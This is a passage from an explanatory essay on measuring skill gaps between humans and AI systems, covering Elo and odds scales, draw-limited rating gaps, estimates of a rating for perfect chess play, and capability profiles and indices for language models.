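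The site's ratings partly depend on hidden quantities, so Straka and colleagues collected all 173,776 ranked games that 14,616 players had played in those two months, and calculated new ratings with everyone starting level. They merged accounts that they knew belonged to the same person. The agent itself had played under two accounts, and they merged these too and removed the games between them. They then applied Elo's rule with three values of K, the factor that determines how much one game moves a rating:

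| K | Agent's lead in points | Chance that another player is rated at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | 156 | 25% |

These chances come from recalculating the ratings 20,000 times, each time on whole days of games drawn at random with repeats. The lead is similar in all three rows, but confidence in it varies. A rating reflects roughly a player's last 400/K games, which is only about ten when K is 40, so someone on a good run can easily reach the top. Three versions of OpenSkill, a system that tracks the uncertainty of each rating, also put the agent first. Among players with at least 100 games, they gave a 0.7% to 2.3% chance that someone else was as good.

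Head-to-head results support the ranking. The agent won 189 games to 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32 to 18 against shimatetsu, the other top human. These scores correspond to Elo gaps of 180 and 100 points.

The order is therefore well established, but the size of the gap is less certain, even with this design. Straka and colleagues estimated how highly rated an opponent would have to be to win half of the games against the agent. Using all the games against humans, they got 132 on the site's own scale, with a range of 120 to 151. The best human had peaked at 109. Using only opponents rated 90 or above, they got 123, with a range of 108 to 217. The agent's overall win rate of 82% also depends on who it played. In the two months, 379 of its 1,069 games against humans were against just two people, Mithraaaa and Kongbai.

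The result also applies only to the ladder's conditions. Players get half a second per action, which suits a program that needs about 32 milliseconds to choose, and people might do better in a slower version of the game.

### Language models rated through an engine

Researchers have placed language models on a human scale less directly, through games against a chess engine with estimated human ratings. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, December 2025) tested more than 50 models, first against an opponent that moved at random. Most could not beat it consistently, often because they broke the rules of the test or failed to give a legal move. The best models then played Dragon 1, an engine with 25 skill levels. Its makers estimate that level 1 has a Chess.com rating of about 250 and that each further level adds 125 points.

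Kolasani and colleagues treated these ratings as exact and looked for the rating at which a model's expected score would equal its actual score. They added 35 rating points because the models always played Black, a slight disadvantage. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, had the highest rating, 758. The average Chess.com player is rated 611, so the result suggests that o3 was a little better than the average user.

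That conclusion depends on the engine's labels being accurate on the computer used for the test, which Kolasani and colleagues didn't check with games against people. A different problem appears in o3's scores. It scored 71.9% against level 5, which has a nominal rating of 750. With the correction for Black, that score alone would give o3 a rating of about 950, and its 3.0% against level 10 would give about 805. Both are above 758, so o3 must have done worse against the weaker levels than a player rated 758 should.

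Time-outs are a likely reason, because Kolasani and colleagues counted them as losses in the games against Dragon 1, and a player who sometimes forfeits will lose points even to the weakest opponent. This resembles the inconsistent player in Bertrand and colleagues' disc rating, and a single number can't describe both how well such a player plays and how often it fails to finish. If Kolasani and colleagues had tested o3 only against levels 5 and 10, its rating would have been higher without any change in the model.

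They did report margins of error, which many claims about engines leave out. These margins cover only chance in the game results, and for the models with the fewest games, 33, the margin can't be much below 120 points. Any error in Dragon 1's ratings would add to that and shift every language model's rating relative to human ratings.

### What a human–machine gap must state

Anyone who gives a careful figure for the rating gap between humans and AI has to name the pool each rating came from and the games that connect the two pools. They also have to state the machine's version, thinking time and computing power, and the humans' time limit, because each of these affects how well the player performs. The margin of error has to include uncertainty from the connecting games as well as from the games within each pool.

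The two lists behind the 811-point gap between Stockfish and Carlsen give the pools and the time limits, but not the games that link the pools or the error in that link. An error of up to 100 points in either direction would put the odds anywhere from 60 to 1 to 189 to 1, instead of 107 to 1. The errors in the cases on Lichess and with Stockfish's skill levels are several times as large. The direction of the error is also unclear. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* suggests that engine lists may underrate engines compared with humans, while an old link to weaker human players would overrate them. Stockfish would win a match despite this uncertainty, but a forecast of how many half-points Carlsen would score in a thousand games depends on the exact gap.

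## The size of a gap: points, odds and the limit of perfect play

Suppose enough games connected the two lists to fix the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen at exactly 811 points. That would settle the forecast for a match, but people who quote the gap usually want to know how much better Stockfish is, or whether an engine with twice that lead would be twice as far ahead. The answer depends on what they count. Take two players who are both ahead of the same opponent, one by 400 points and the other by 800:

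| What one counts | Lead of 400 points | Lead of 800 points | Larger lead divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 400 | 800 | 2 |
| Odds | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 |
| Expected score above 50% | 40.9 percentage points | 49.0 percentage points | 1.2 |

So the second player is twice as far ahead, or ten times, or 1.2 times, although every row describes the same games.

### Order, distance and ratio

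Statisticians sort scales by which comparisons stay true when the units change. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart first and second were. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention. Warming a room from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the change from 10 to 20, and that stays true in Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

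A correct ranking of players is an ordinal scale and requires only transitivity. Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out that Elo ratings form an interval scale, in which differences carry meaning but the zero and the unit are conventions. On that scale, Stockfish, at 3,642, is as far ahead of Carlsen as Carlsen is ahead of a player rated 2,020.

Even this comparison depends on additivity. If gaps don't add up, a gap of 811 points near the top of the list needn't mean the same as one in the middle, and the ratings may only be good for ranking players.

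### Straight lines and exponential curves

Elo's alternative scale, on which a champion has a rating in the millions, turns the interval scale into a ratio scale. Ed Felten (2018), in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls this kind of rating ExpElo. If R is a player's Elo rating, one can define the ExpElo rating as

X = 10^(R/400)

which is the strength in the Bradley–Terry model. On this scale "twice as strong" has a definite meaning, which is odds of 2 to 1, or a gap of 120 Elo points.

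Felten had earlier published a graph showing that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for decades. Computers and algorithms had improved exponentially over the same period, so Felten concluded that exponential improvements in AI's inputs sometimes produce slower than exponential improvements in performance. Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality.

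Felten answered that the two scales make identical predictions, so no game result can be evidence for one over the other. He puts the historical growth at about 50 Elo points a year. An engine that improves at that rate for 40 years gains 2,000 points, while its ExpElo rating grows by a third every year and ends up 100,000 times as high. On either scale, each year's engine would score about 57% against the previous year's. The same ambiguity affects any growing quantity, because taking exponentials turns linear growth into exponential growth, and taking logarithms reverses this.

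Felten still prefers Elo, because chess officials chose it long before anyone was arguing about AI and divided players into classes of equal width in Elo points. That is a good defence against the suspicion that Felten picked a scale to suit the conclusion. But Arpad Elo kept the 200-point classes because players were used to them, so they are weaker evidence about the nature of chess skill.

One commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that we can only rank intelligences, so any number for their ability is arbitrary and its growth proves nothing. Felten accepted that this was arguably correct for chess, but replied that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong. Another reader doubted that this helps, because if one student gets 50% on a maths test and another gets 75%, it isn't clear that the second is 50% better at maths.

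For chess, Liedes goes slightly too far, because game results show more than a ranking. They also show whether a lead is narrow or wide and, where gaps add up, whether two leads are equal. They can't show whether equal leads are equal differences in skill or equal multiples of it. Whether progress in chess was linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

### How wide the human range is

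The same choice was behind a long online dispute about human ability. A familiar diagram of intelligence puts the village idiot and Einstein close together on a line, with a lot of room above them. One writer objected that in many fields the median person is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. The writer estimated that in chess, the gap between Carlsen and the median is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median and a very weak player. The width of the human range matters for forecasting AI because it affects how long machines take to cross it.

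A critic of this estimate suggested rough ratings of about 0 for the weakest players and 1,000 for the median person who plays chess. With Carlsen at 2,850, the two sides of the dispute get these results:

| Gap | Rating points | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Median player over very weak player | 1,000 | 316 to 1 |
| Carlsen over median player | 1,850 | 42,170 to 1 |
| Upper gap divided by lower gap | 1.85 | 133 |

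The writer and the critic did not dispute each other's arithmetic, but they used different measures. The writer counted odds and concluded that the upper gap was more than 100 times as large as the lower one, while the critic counted points and concluded that it was less than twice as large.

The critic's main argument was that if one gap is twice as large as another, two copies of the smaller one, laid end to end, should fill the larger. Moving up from the median player by the gap between the weak player and the median player leads to someone rated 2,000. Moving up by the same gap again leads to someone rated 3,000, which is above Carlsen. So the gap between the median player and Carlsen, supposedly over 100 times as large as the smaller gap, doesn't have room for two copies of it.

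Odds multiply from one player to the next. If B has odds of 2 to 1 against A, and C has odds of 200 to 1 against B, then C has odds of 400 to 1 against A. Distances on a line add, so placing the three players on a line, as the diagram of the idiot and Einstein does, requires a measure that adds when odds multiply. Only the logarithm of the odds does this, and rating points are that logarithm in a particular choice of units.

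The critic also gave a more everyday example, in which someone gains 50 points by solving puzzles and another 50 by studying openings. The puzzles alone multiply the player's odds by 1.33, and both together multiply them by 1.78, although it seems natural to call the total gain twice the improvement from the puzzles.

The writer disagreed, arguing that a logarithmic scale compresses some underlying quantity, so one should undo the logarithm before comparing gaps. The critic doubted that such a quantity exists, and added that one could instead measure something else, such as how quickly a player finds a good new move in a well-known opening. Carlsen might be at least 100 times faster at this than the median player. The best players will be far ahead of everyone else on any measure that counts what only the best can do.

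The critic is more convincing about the diagram, because distances on a line have to add up. Odds are more useful to someone who wants to know how many games the weaker player would need to score a point. But the ratings themselves are uncertain. A player who chooses moves at random might be a reasonable stand-in for the weakest possible human. Such a program was rated 477 in a tournament of mostly comic chess programs, while someone in another discussion guessed −300. Moving the bottom of the range from 477 to −300 lowers the ratio between the two gaps from about 2,100 to 24 in odds, but only from 3.5 to 1.4 in points, which is fairly stable.

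### Gaps too large to measure

Nobody has watched Carlsen play 42,171 games against a median player to see whether he loses one. A large gap is hard to measure directly because the weaker player almost never scores. If there are no draws, the chance that the stronger player wins all of 100 games is the expected score raised to the hundredth power:

| True gap | Chance of a 100–0 result | Wins in a row needed to establish a gap at least this large |
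|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.007% | about 30 |
| 800 | 37% | about 300 |
| 1,200 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 1,600 | 99% | about 30,000 |

A 100–0 result is nearly certain if the gap is 1,600 points, likely if it is 1,200 and unsurprising if it is 800. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result establishes only that the gap is at least about 607 points. The last column uses the same confidence level. Establishing each further 400 points takes ten times as many games.

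The formula that turns results into a gap also fails for perfect scores. ChessBase's *MinStrength* gives the example of Bobby Fischer's 6–0 win over Bent Larsen, who was rated 2,660. Fischer's performance rating, the rating at which the formula would predict exactly the results he got, was infinite after the first game and still infinite after the sixth. The article proposes an alternative, MinStrength, that gives more credit for a longer run of wins. It puts Fischer at 2,426 after one win and 2,737 after six.

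If two engines each beat the same person 100–0, those games don't show which engine is stronger, let alone whether one is twice as far ahead of the person. Gaps of 1,200 points or more therefore come from adding up smaller gaps, not from the result of an actual match. IQ figures far beyond the human range have a similar weakness.

### How draws shrink a gap

Draws create the opposite problem, because a player can be clearly stronger and still have only a small lead in points. In *Truth From Zero?*, Regan (2017) discusses the match in which DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero's score of 64% corresponds to a gap of only 100 points. Critics complained that the conditions handicapped Stockfish, which had to spend exactly one minute on every move and had too little memory for its 64 processor threads, but a 64% score would give the same gap in a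 fairer match.

The engine programmer Ed Schröder reports a larger test with almost the same score in *Diary STC rating list*. In January 2026, the latest Stockfish played 27,000 fast games against other engines, with 8,937 wins, 16,705 draws and 1,358 losses. That is again 64%, or 100 points. Without the draws, Stockfish's score would be 87%, a gap of 327 points, while the gap for AlphaZero, which lost no games, would be infinite. The Elo formula gives both results the same gap when draws are included because it uses only the average score.

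There is a simple limit on the gap that a given share of draws allows. If a fraction d of the games end in draws, the weaker player gets at least d/2 of the points, so the gap can't be larger than

400 × log10((2 − d) / d)

| Share of draws | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 2% | 798 |
| 10% | 512 |
| 50% | 191 |
| 72% | 100 |
| 90% | 35 |

AlphaZero's 100-point lead was the largest possible in a match with 72% draws. As players improve and draw more often, the same advantage in move quality may produce fewer rating points.

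This makes it risky to compare gaps across games. Regan notes that the best programs of 2017 were over 1,500 points ahead of the best humans in Go and in shogi (Japanese chess), but less than 700 points ahead in chess. These figures come from separate rating lists, which makes them hard to compare, but Regan attributes the difference to the many draws in chess. The smaller gap doesn't show that computers had mastered chess less thoroughly than Go, because draws may have limited how far ahead they could get.

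### The rating of perfect play

Draws also suggest that chess ratings have a ceiling. No player can be better than perfect, and if a strong engine can sometimes draw against a perfect player, the perfect player's rating can't be infinitely higher than the engine's.

Felten calculates how far a perfect player could be rated above a player who rarely errs. Suppose Alice makes a non-optimal move 1% of the time and her games last 50 moves a side. She then makes one error every two games on average, so Felten assumes that she plays half of her games without error. In those games she does as well as a perfect opponent. If chess is a draw with perfect play, she draws them. If White can force a win, she wins with White and loses with Black, which also averages half a point. Even if she loses every game in which she errs, she scores at least 25%. The perfect player's rating, jokingly called the "rating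 of God", is therefore at most about 200 points above hers.

More generally, if a player errs with probability e on each of n moves, and the errors are independent, the score against perfect play is at least

½ × (1 − e)^n

For Alice this gives 30% and a ceiling 145 points above her, slightly closer than in Felten's simplified version. In a longer game, the ceiling can be further above a player with the same error rate. With 150 moves a side, Alice's error rate would guarantee her only 11%, and the ceiling could be 362 points above her.

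The best-known estimate of the ceiling in chess comes from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master who uses engines to judge the quality of human moves. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, fitted a straight line to the games of players rated 2,200 to 2,700:

rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error

The average error is how much worse the player's moves are than the engine's best move, on a scale adjusted for how one-sided the position is. Players rated 2,700 had an average error of 0.0572, for which the line gives a rating of 2,689. For zero error, it gives 3,571. Regan thought this reasonable, because if a 2,800 player such as Vladimir Kramnik could draw one game in fifty against any opponent, no opponent could have a rating above about 3,600. Drawing one game and losing the other 49 is a score of 1%, which corresponds to a gap of 798 points.

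The line extends almost 900 points beyond the players it was fitted to, and its measure of error relies on one engine, Rybka 3, at a search depth of 13. The argument about Kramnik doesn't depend on the line, but nobody knows whether he could draw one game in fifty.

In 2017 Regan defended a ceiling of 3,500 to 3,600 with a similar argument about engines. Regan assumed that the best engines of the day, slightly randomised, could score 10 to 15% against any strategy. Stockfish was then rated 3,226 on the list of the TCEC, an engine championship, so a score of 10% would put the ceiling at 3,608 and 15% would put it at 3,527. Regan also described the assumption as drawing two or three games in twenty, but that would be a score of only 5 to 7.5%, which could put the ceiling around 3,700.

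In a newer version, Regan's lecture notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025) call a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. Regan finds it plausible that the best engines are top-class at slow time limits if they vary their moves a little. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be more than about 200 points above it, so perfect play can't be rated higher than the 3,800s. Regan gives 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range.

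In the same notes, Regan repeated the extrapolation with newer games and different measures of quality, and the results are a good reason to be wary of the earlier straight lines. Average error in games from the second half of 2024 put perfect play at only 3,193, well below existing engines, while the share of moves that match the engine's first choice put it above 5,000. The engine used to judge the moves plays at about 3,100 to 3,200 in this setting, so it can't reliably identify a much stronger player's mistakes. Regan warns that any estimate above 3,100 from these data needs other support.

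Estimates from other methods vary even more. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit at about 4,000, arguing that chess is essentially a draw and that a strong enough player can always steer towards one. That explains why there should be a limit but not why it should be 4,000. A reader of the article had extrapolated the rising share of draws between engines around 2010 and got about 3,800. Someone else drew a straight line through draw rates, and it reached 100% at a rating of 5,237.

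One can also extrapolate from search depth. In games between versions of the engine Houdini, each further half-move of search added about 66 points. If that gain stayed constant from a depth of 20, where the rating was about 2,894, to a depth of 80, the rating would reach 6,872. However, the eightieth half-move would probably help less than the twentieth.

### Engines above the old ceiling

Ratings on engine lists have since passed 3,600. Stockfish's 811-point lead over Carlsen was based on a CCRL rating of 3,642, and by April 2026 the same list had Stockfish at 3,652. In February 2026, Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* listed even the fifth-placed engine at 3,722. Banks's (2026) *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* lists Stockfish 18 at 3,829 in one variant with rearranged starting positions and at 4,093 in another, Fischer random chess.

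These numbers don't directly refute Regan's estimate, because each list has its own zero. Regan considered the TCEC's ratings closer to the human scale than the CCRL's, which were about 200 points higher in 2017. In an April 2026 talk, *Chess Research and Public Interests*, Regan (2026) still quoted Stockfish 16 at 3,544. But the higher numbers do show that a rating of "3,600" means little without the name of the list.

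The estimate for perfect play has also changed. In 2018 Felten used the figure of 3,600 and expected ratings to level off within a few years, with AlphaZero perhaps 100 points below perfect play. By 2025 Regan's range extended to 4,000. A ceiling calculated by adding 200 points to the best engine's rating rises whenever that rating does. The calculation is sound if the engine can score 25% against any opponent, but testing that would require a perfect one.

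The 2017 estimate can still be tested. In the comments on *Truth From Zero?*, Regan said that a program scoring over 90% against a slightly randomised Stockfish 8 would count against it. This is a better test than any comparison between rating lists.

Peter Gerdes, another commenter there, thought such a program was quite possible in principle. Felten's calculation treats Alice's error rate as fixed, but a perfect opponent could seek out the positions where she is most likely to err. She might make one error in every two games against ordinary engines and several per game against an opponent that targeted her weaknesses. The Go adversary exploited a similar weakness in KataGo, whose ordinary games rarely included rings. Gerdes also doubted that Stockfish often plays a whole game without a mistake, given how often strong engines disagree about the best move. This second point is weaker, because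 engines can prefer different moves that are both perfect.

Regan replied that randomising Stockfish should make it hard to prepare a trap in advance, and that the claim already covers every possible opponent, because "God" is a "universal quantifier" rather than a player. Gerdes accepted the clarification. The disagreement is about whether the engines' remaining errors are scattered, as Felten's calculation requires, or concentrated in kinds of position that an opponent can bring about.

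### Two unbeatable players

Gerdes's objection also raises the question of which moves a perfect player would choose. In a drawn position, many moves may keep the draw, and the definition of perfect play doesn't determine which one to play.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue imagined two players, both perfect in this sense. The first sets traps, playing like a version of the engine Leela that is good at beating people from inferior positions, but never makes a move that would turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. The second offers a draw as soon as the position is a theoretical draw. If the opponent declines, it heads for positions with as few chances as possible to go wrong.

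Assume that chess is a draw and that people accept the offers. The first player beats human opponents practically every time, while the second draws with all of them. If both play in a pool of people rated 1,000, and the trap-setter scores 99.9%, their ratings are:

| Player | Score against people | Rating | Can it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap-setter | 99.9% | 2,200 | No |
| Draw-offerer | 50% | 1,000 | No |

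Although the gap is 1,200 points, the two would draw every game against each other. The draw-offerer's rating depends entirely on its opponents' ratings. In a pool of grandmasters rated 2,700, it would be rated 2,700 without playing any better. Its rating in either pool doesn't show that it is unbeatable.

The example is extreme and relies partly on opponents agreeing to draws. A weak player who kept declining would eventually blunder, and the draw-offerer would then have to keep the win. But the distinction matters for ordinary engines too. The developer of one strong engine expects that, if both played Stockfish, a program that picks at random among moves that keep the theoretical result would be thousands of points below one that chooses the moves its opponent handles worst.

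Human champions may differ in the same way. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, compared world championship games with an engine's preferred moves. Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand were about equally accurate, losing 0.41 and 0.40 expected points per game to inaccuracies. But Carlsen came out ahead on a measure that also counts results, and Ismail suggests that Carlsen's style provokes more mistakes. The difference is small and rests on 56 games by Carlsen and 88 by Anand. Ismail notes that playing the engine's first choice doesn't usually win games at the top, because elite opponents know those moves from their preparation.

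So there is no single rating of perfect play. Regan's ceiling can still make sense as the highest rating any strategy could reach against a stated set of opponents, though a player who never errs may be rated far below it.

### How much room a game has

In some smaller games, the rating of perfect play can be measured instead of guessed. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studied programs for Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9, so the paper sets MoHex's rating to zero, where the choice of zero would otherwise be arbitrary, and rates every other program by its distance from MoHex. That distance could differ for another perfect player, which might choose different moves in lost positions and win more often against programs that make mistakes.

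*Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) uses ratings to compare games. It defines a game's "playing-level complexity" as the gap between the strongest available player and a naive one. The gap can be divided into levels 70 points apart, so that a player one level above another scores 60% against them. With a beginner at 0 and Stockfish at 3,642, chess would have 52 levels. The count depends on which players exist, since a stronger program adds levels even if the rules stay the same. It also depends on rating gaps being additive. The researchers calculated the total gap in two ways that should agree if the Elo model holds, but the results differed in their experiments.

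A careful ten-year-old can learn to draw every game of tic-tac-toe, even against a perfect player, so the gap between them at that game is zero, however much more the other player can do elsewhere. Chess has many more levels of skill than tic-tac-toe, but it also has a limit. Even if an engine became a million times faster or understood chess far more deeply, its lead over Carlsen couldn't exceed the limit set by how often he can draw against perfect play.

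## Capability profiles: one number for many skills

Even an accurate Elo rating covers only the game in which the player earned it. Stockfish plays chess far better than Carlsen, but it can't add up a restaurant bill. Comparing a person with an AI across many activities requires a capability profile for each that lists levels on many skills without averaging them.

Sometimes two profiles are easy to compare. Agent A dominates agent B if A is at least as good on every skill and better on at least one. If neither dominates the other, the order depends on how much each skill counts. Here are an invented person and an invented AI, each marked out of 100 on three tests:

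| Skill | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 95 |
| Programming | 55 | 90 |
| Running a small shop | 70 | 40 |

If all three tests count equally, the AI averages 75 and the person 62. If the shop counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the person averages 65 and the AI 61. The person moves ahead when the weight on the shop passes 54%. Changing the weights can reverse the order of any two profiles when neither dominates the other, because putting nearly all the weight on a skill where one agent is better places that agent first.

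A total score can also weight some skills more than others without anyone noticing. If the examiners marked the shop test out of 300 and added up the marks, the person would win by 325 to 305. An Elo rating fitted to a mixture of tasks also has hidden weights, because the more often a kind of task comes up, the more it counts.

Chess also combines many skills, and Stockfish beats every human even though it misjudges fortresses that a beginner can recognise. But each chess game has a result, and over many games the results determine how much openings, tactics and fortresses matter. There is no comparable way to determine how much mathematics matters relative to running a shop.

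Dominance also gets harder as the list of skills gets longer. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of being better than a person at each skill, independently of the others. It then has a 60% chance of being better at all of ten skills, but only an 8% chance of being better at all of fifty.

### A pentathlon with two winners

Lanctot and colleagues use an imaginary pentathlon to show what Elo ratings do with profiles. Three agents compete in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis, and each event ranks them by its own measure, such as time or points. To calculate ratings, one counts every placing above another agent as a win. C finishes above A in most of the events, and above B in most of them, yet A and C get the same Elo rating. These standings produce that result:

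| Event | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 5 | B | C | A |

C beats both A and B by three events to two, and A beats B by four to one. A and C therefore each win six of their ten comparisons. When every pair meets equally often, Elo ranks players by their average scores, so A and C tie, with B 147 points below them. Their equal ratings imply an even contest between A and C, although C won 60% of the events between them.

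Whether C deserves to win depends on what the pentathlon is for. C is the best choice for someone who wants the agent most likely to beat any given rival. But if event 1 matters twice as much as each of the others, A is the better choice, because counting event 1 twice gives A eight wins out of twelve and C six.

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter who ranks the agents, and choosing a voting rule to combine the rankings. This avoids adding up scores in different units, such as seconds and goals, and the evaluator sets the weight of each task openly. An evaluator might want a rule that always picks an agent who beats every other head to head, and that also ensures an agent who comes first on two separate batches of tasks comes first on the combined batch. No rule that names a single winner without using chance can guarantee both. They favour a method called maximal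 lotteries, which satisfies both conditions but sometimes gives probabilities instead of a single winner. Since the method uses only rankings, a narrow win on a task counts as much as a large one, and the result doesn't show how far ahead any agent is.

### When skills rise and fall together

A single number is most informative when agents who are better at one skill are usually better at the others. If this were always true, any way of weighting the skills would rank the agents in the same order.

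A single number can partly summarise a person's mental skills. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern in many sets of mental tests. Statisticians summarise it with a general factor, a single quantity for each person that best accounts for the correlations between the tests. It typically explains somewhat less than half of the differences in people's scores. An IQ score is therefore useful for forecasting, but people with the same score can still have quite different strengths and weaknesses. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the results of one account for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

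Language models also have a general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a strong one in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) found that, after general capability, the next pattern separated models that were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. Burnham called this pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which had the first profile.

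The research group Epoch AI relies on the general factor for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In the theory's standard form, a model of capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

E = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the Elo formula with a benchmark as the opponent. The number a determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, much like consistency in a disc rating. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, if other results connect them. This is useful because a test stops separating strong models once their scores approach the highest achievable score. Understanding AI points out that a model can't legitimately score much above 93% on MMLU, once a standard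 exam, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors.

The index moves with other measures, which suggests that it captures more than the quirks of the benchmarks behind it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024. A measure by the evaluator METR, based on how long software tasks take people, began to rise 40% faster in October of that year.

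Scores on different tests agree partly because the comparisons include both old and new models. Developers have trained each generation with more computing power and better methods, which raises nearly every score, so the general factor partly reflects when a model came out. The leading models in any given month differ little overall, and their skill profiles matter more, just as style matters more between chess players with similar ratings.

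### Whether a scale for models can place people

A factor that describes the differences between models well need not describe the difference between a model and a person. Suppose three models and a person take two tests:

| | Recalling facts | Planning a week's errands |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 20 |
| Middle model | 60 | 30 |
| Newer model | 80 | 40 |
| Person | 10 | 70 |

These figures are invented too. One number is enough to describe each model, because every model's planning score is exactly half its recall score. But the person scores below the oldest model at recall and above the newest at planning, so no position on the models' scale fits both scores. Testing a hundred more models with the same ratio would strengthen the factor but wouldn't help place the person.

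In the formula for the index, a test's difficulty D has to be the same for everyone who takes it. That is a reasonable approximation for models trained in similar ways, but much less safe for people, who may find the errands easy and the recall hard. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* likewise says that cognitive ability has many dimensions and that there is "no good global metric for comparison across different organisms". AI Impacts still thinks a rough spectrum of performance makes sense, and argues from it that the human range is wide. Even so, placing a person on that spectrum requires tests that people have taken.

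Linking a person's ratings to those of AI models is harder than linking the rating pools of chess players and engines. A single correction could join the two chess lists if rating gaps were additive, but the person and the models may need a different correction for every skill.

### How uneven current models are

An uneven AI profile is usually called "jagged". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the term to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses it for models that perform at expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. The paper proposes measuring this unevenness directly and reporting it as a profile.

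A test by Epoch AI's staff shows how much an index can leave out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the staff gave six models tasks from their daily work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable averaged 82% on the staff's tasks and Astra 65%. No model met the standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. A benchmark with clear right answers may not reveal these weaknesses.

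The same two models rank in the opposite order on other kinds of work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps. Astra also passed more than twice as many assignments as Fable on a legal benchmark. The first comparison isn't quite even, because Fable's score covers 113 of the 122 tasks and Astra's covers all of them. But a customer choosing between the two would do better to compare them on the work they need done than on the index.

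In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes Astra as high in intelligence and low in wisdom because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. On the overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the leading models tied at 62 points unless Fable ran at its most expensive setting.

Breaking an index into parts can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put the earlier GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Much of Astra's overall lead came from mathematics, where it scored a record 170.

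Dominance does occur between real models, at least over a short list of tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these percentages:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |

Fable dominates GPT-6 Astra here, and it also led by 64.9 to 29.8 on a test of controlling a simulated robot. Whether Fable ranks above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon depends on the weights. Fable has the higher average if programming counts for more than about 22%, and otherwise Carbon does.

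Benchmark makers disagree about such weights. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government and real estate. They think other benchmarks are wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI will have most of its effect in a few of them. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx despite being, in their words, bad at software engineering. Their choice of fields makes sense for an investor following the best models, but a civil servant wondering which parts of the office AI could take over would want the fields they left out.

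### What human–AI ratings measure outside board games

Some ratings put people and AI on one scale for activities other than board games. The best known come from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Entrants usually have two or three hours to solve a set of short, self-contained problems, and a computer checks their programs. The site treats finishing above someone much like beating them at chess, and it uses the same 400-point formula to calculate how many other entrants a person should finish above.

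OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, gave its model o3 a rating of 2,724, above nearly all human entrants, by scoring its answers to past contest problems as if it had taken part. The human results were already on record, so this rating is tied to the human scale much more directly than Stockfish's. But the rating measures how well an entrant solves small, exactly specified puzzles against the clock. Contestants don't have to find out what a customer wants, change a large program without breaking it or keep it running for years.

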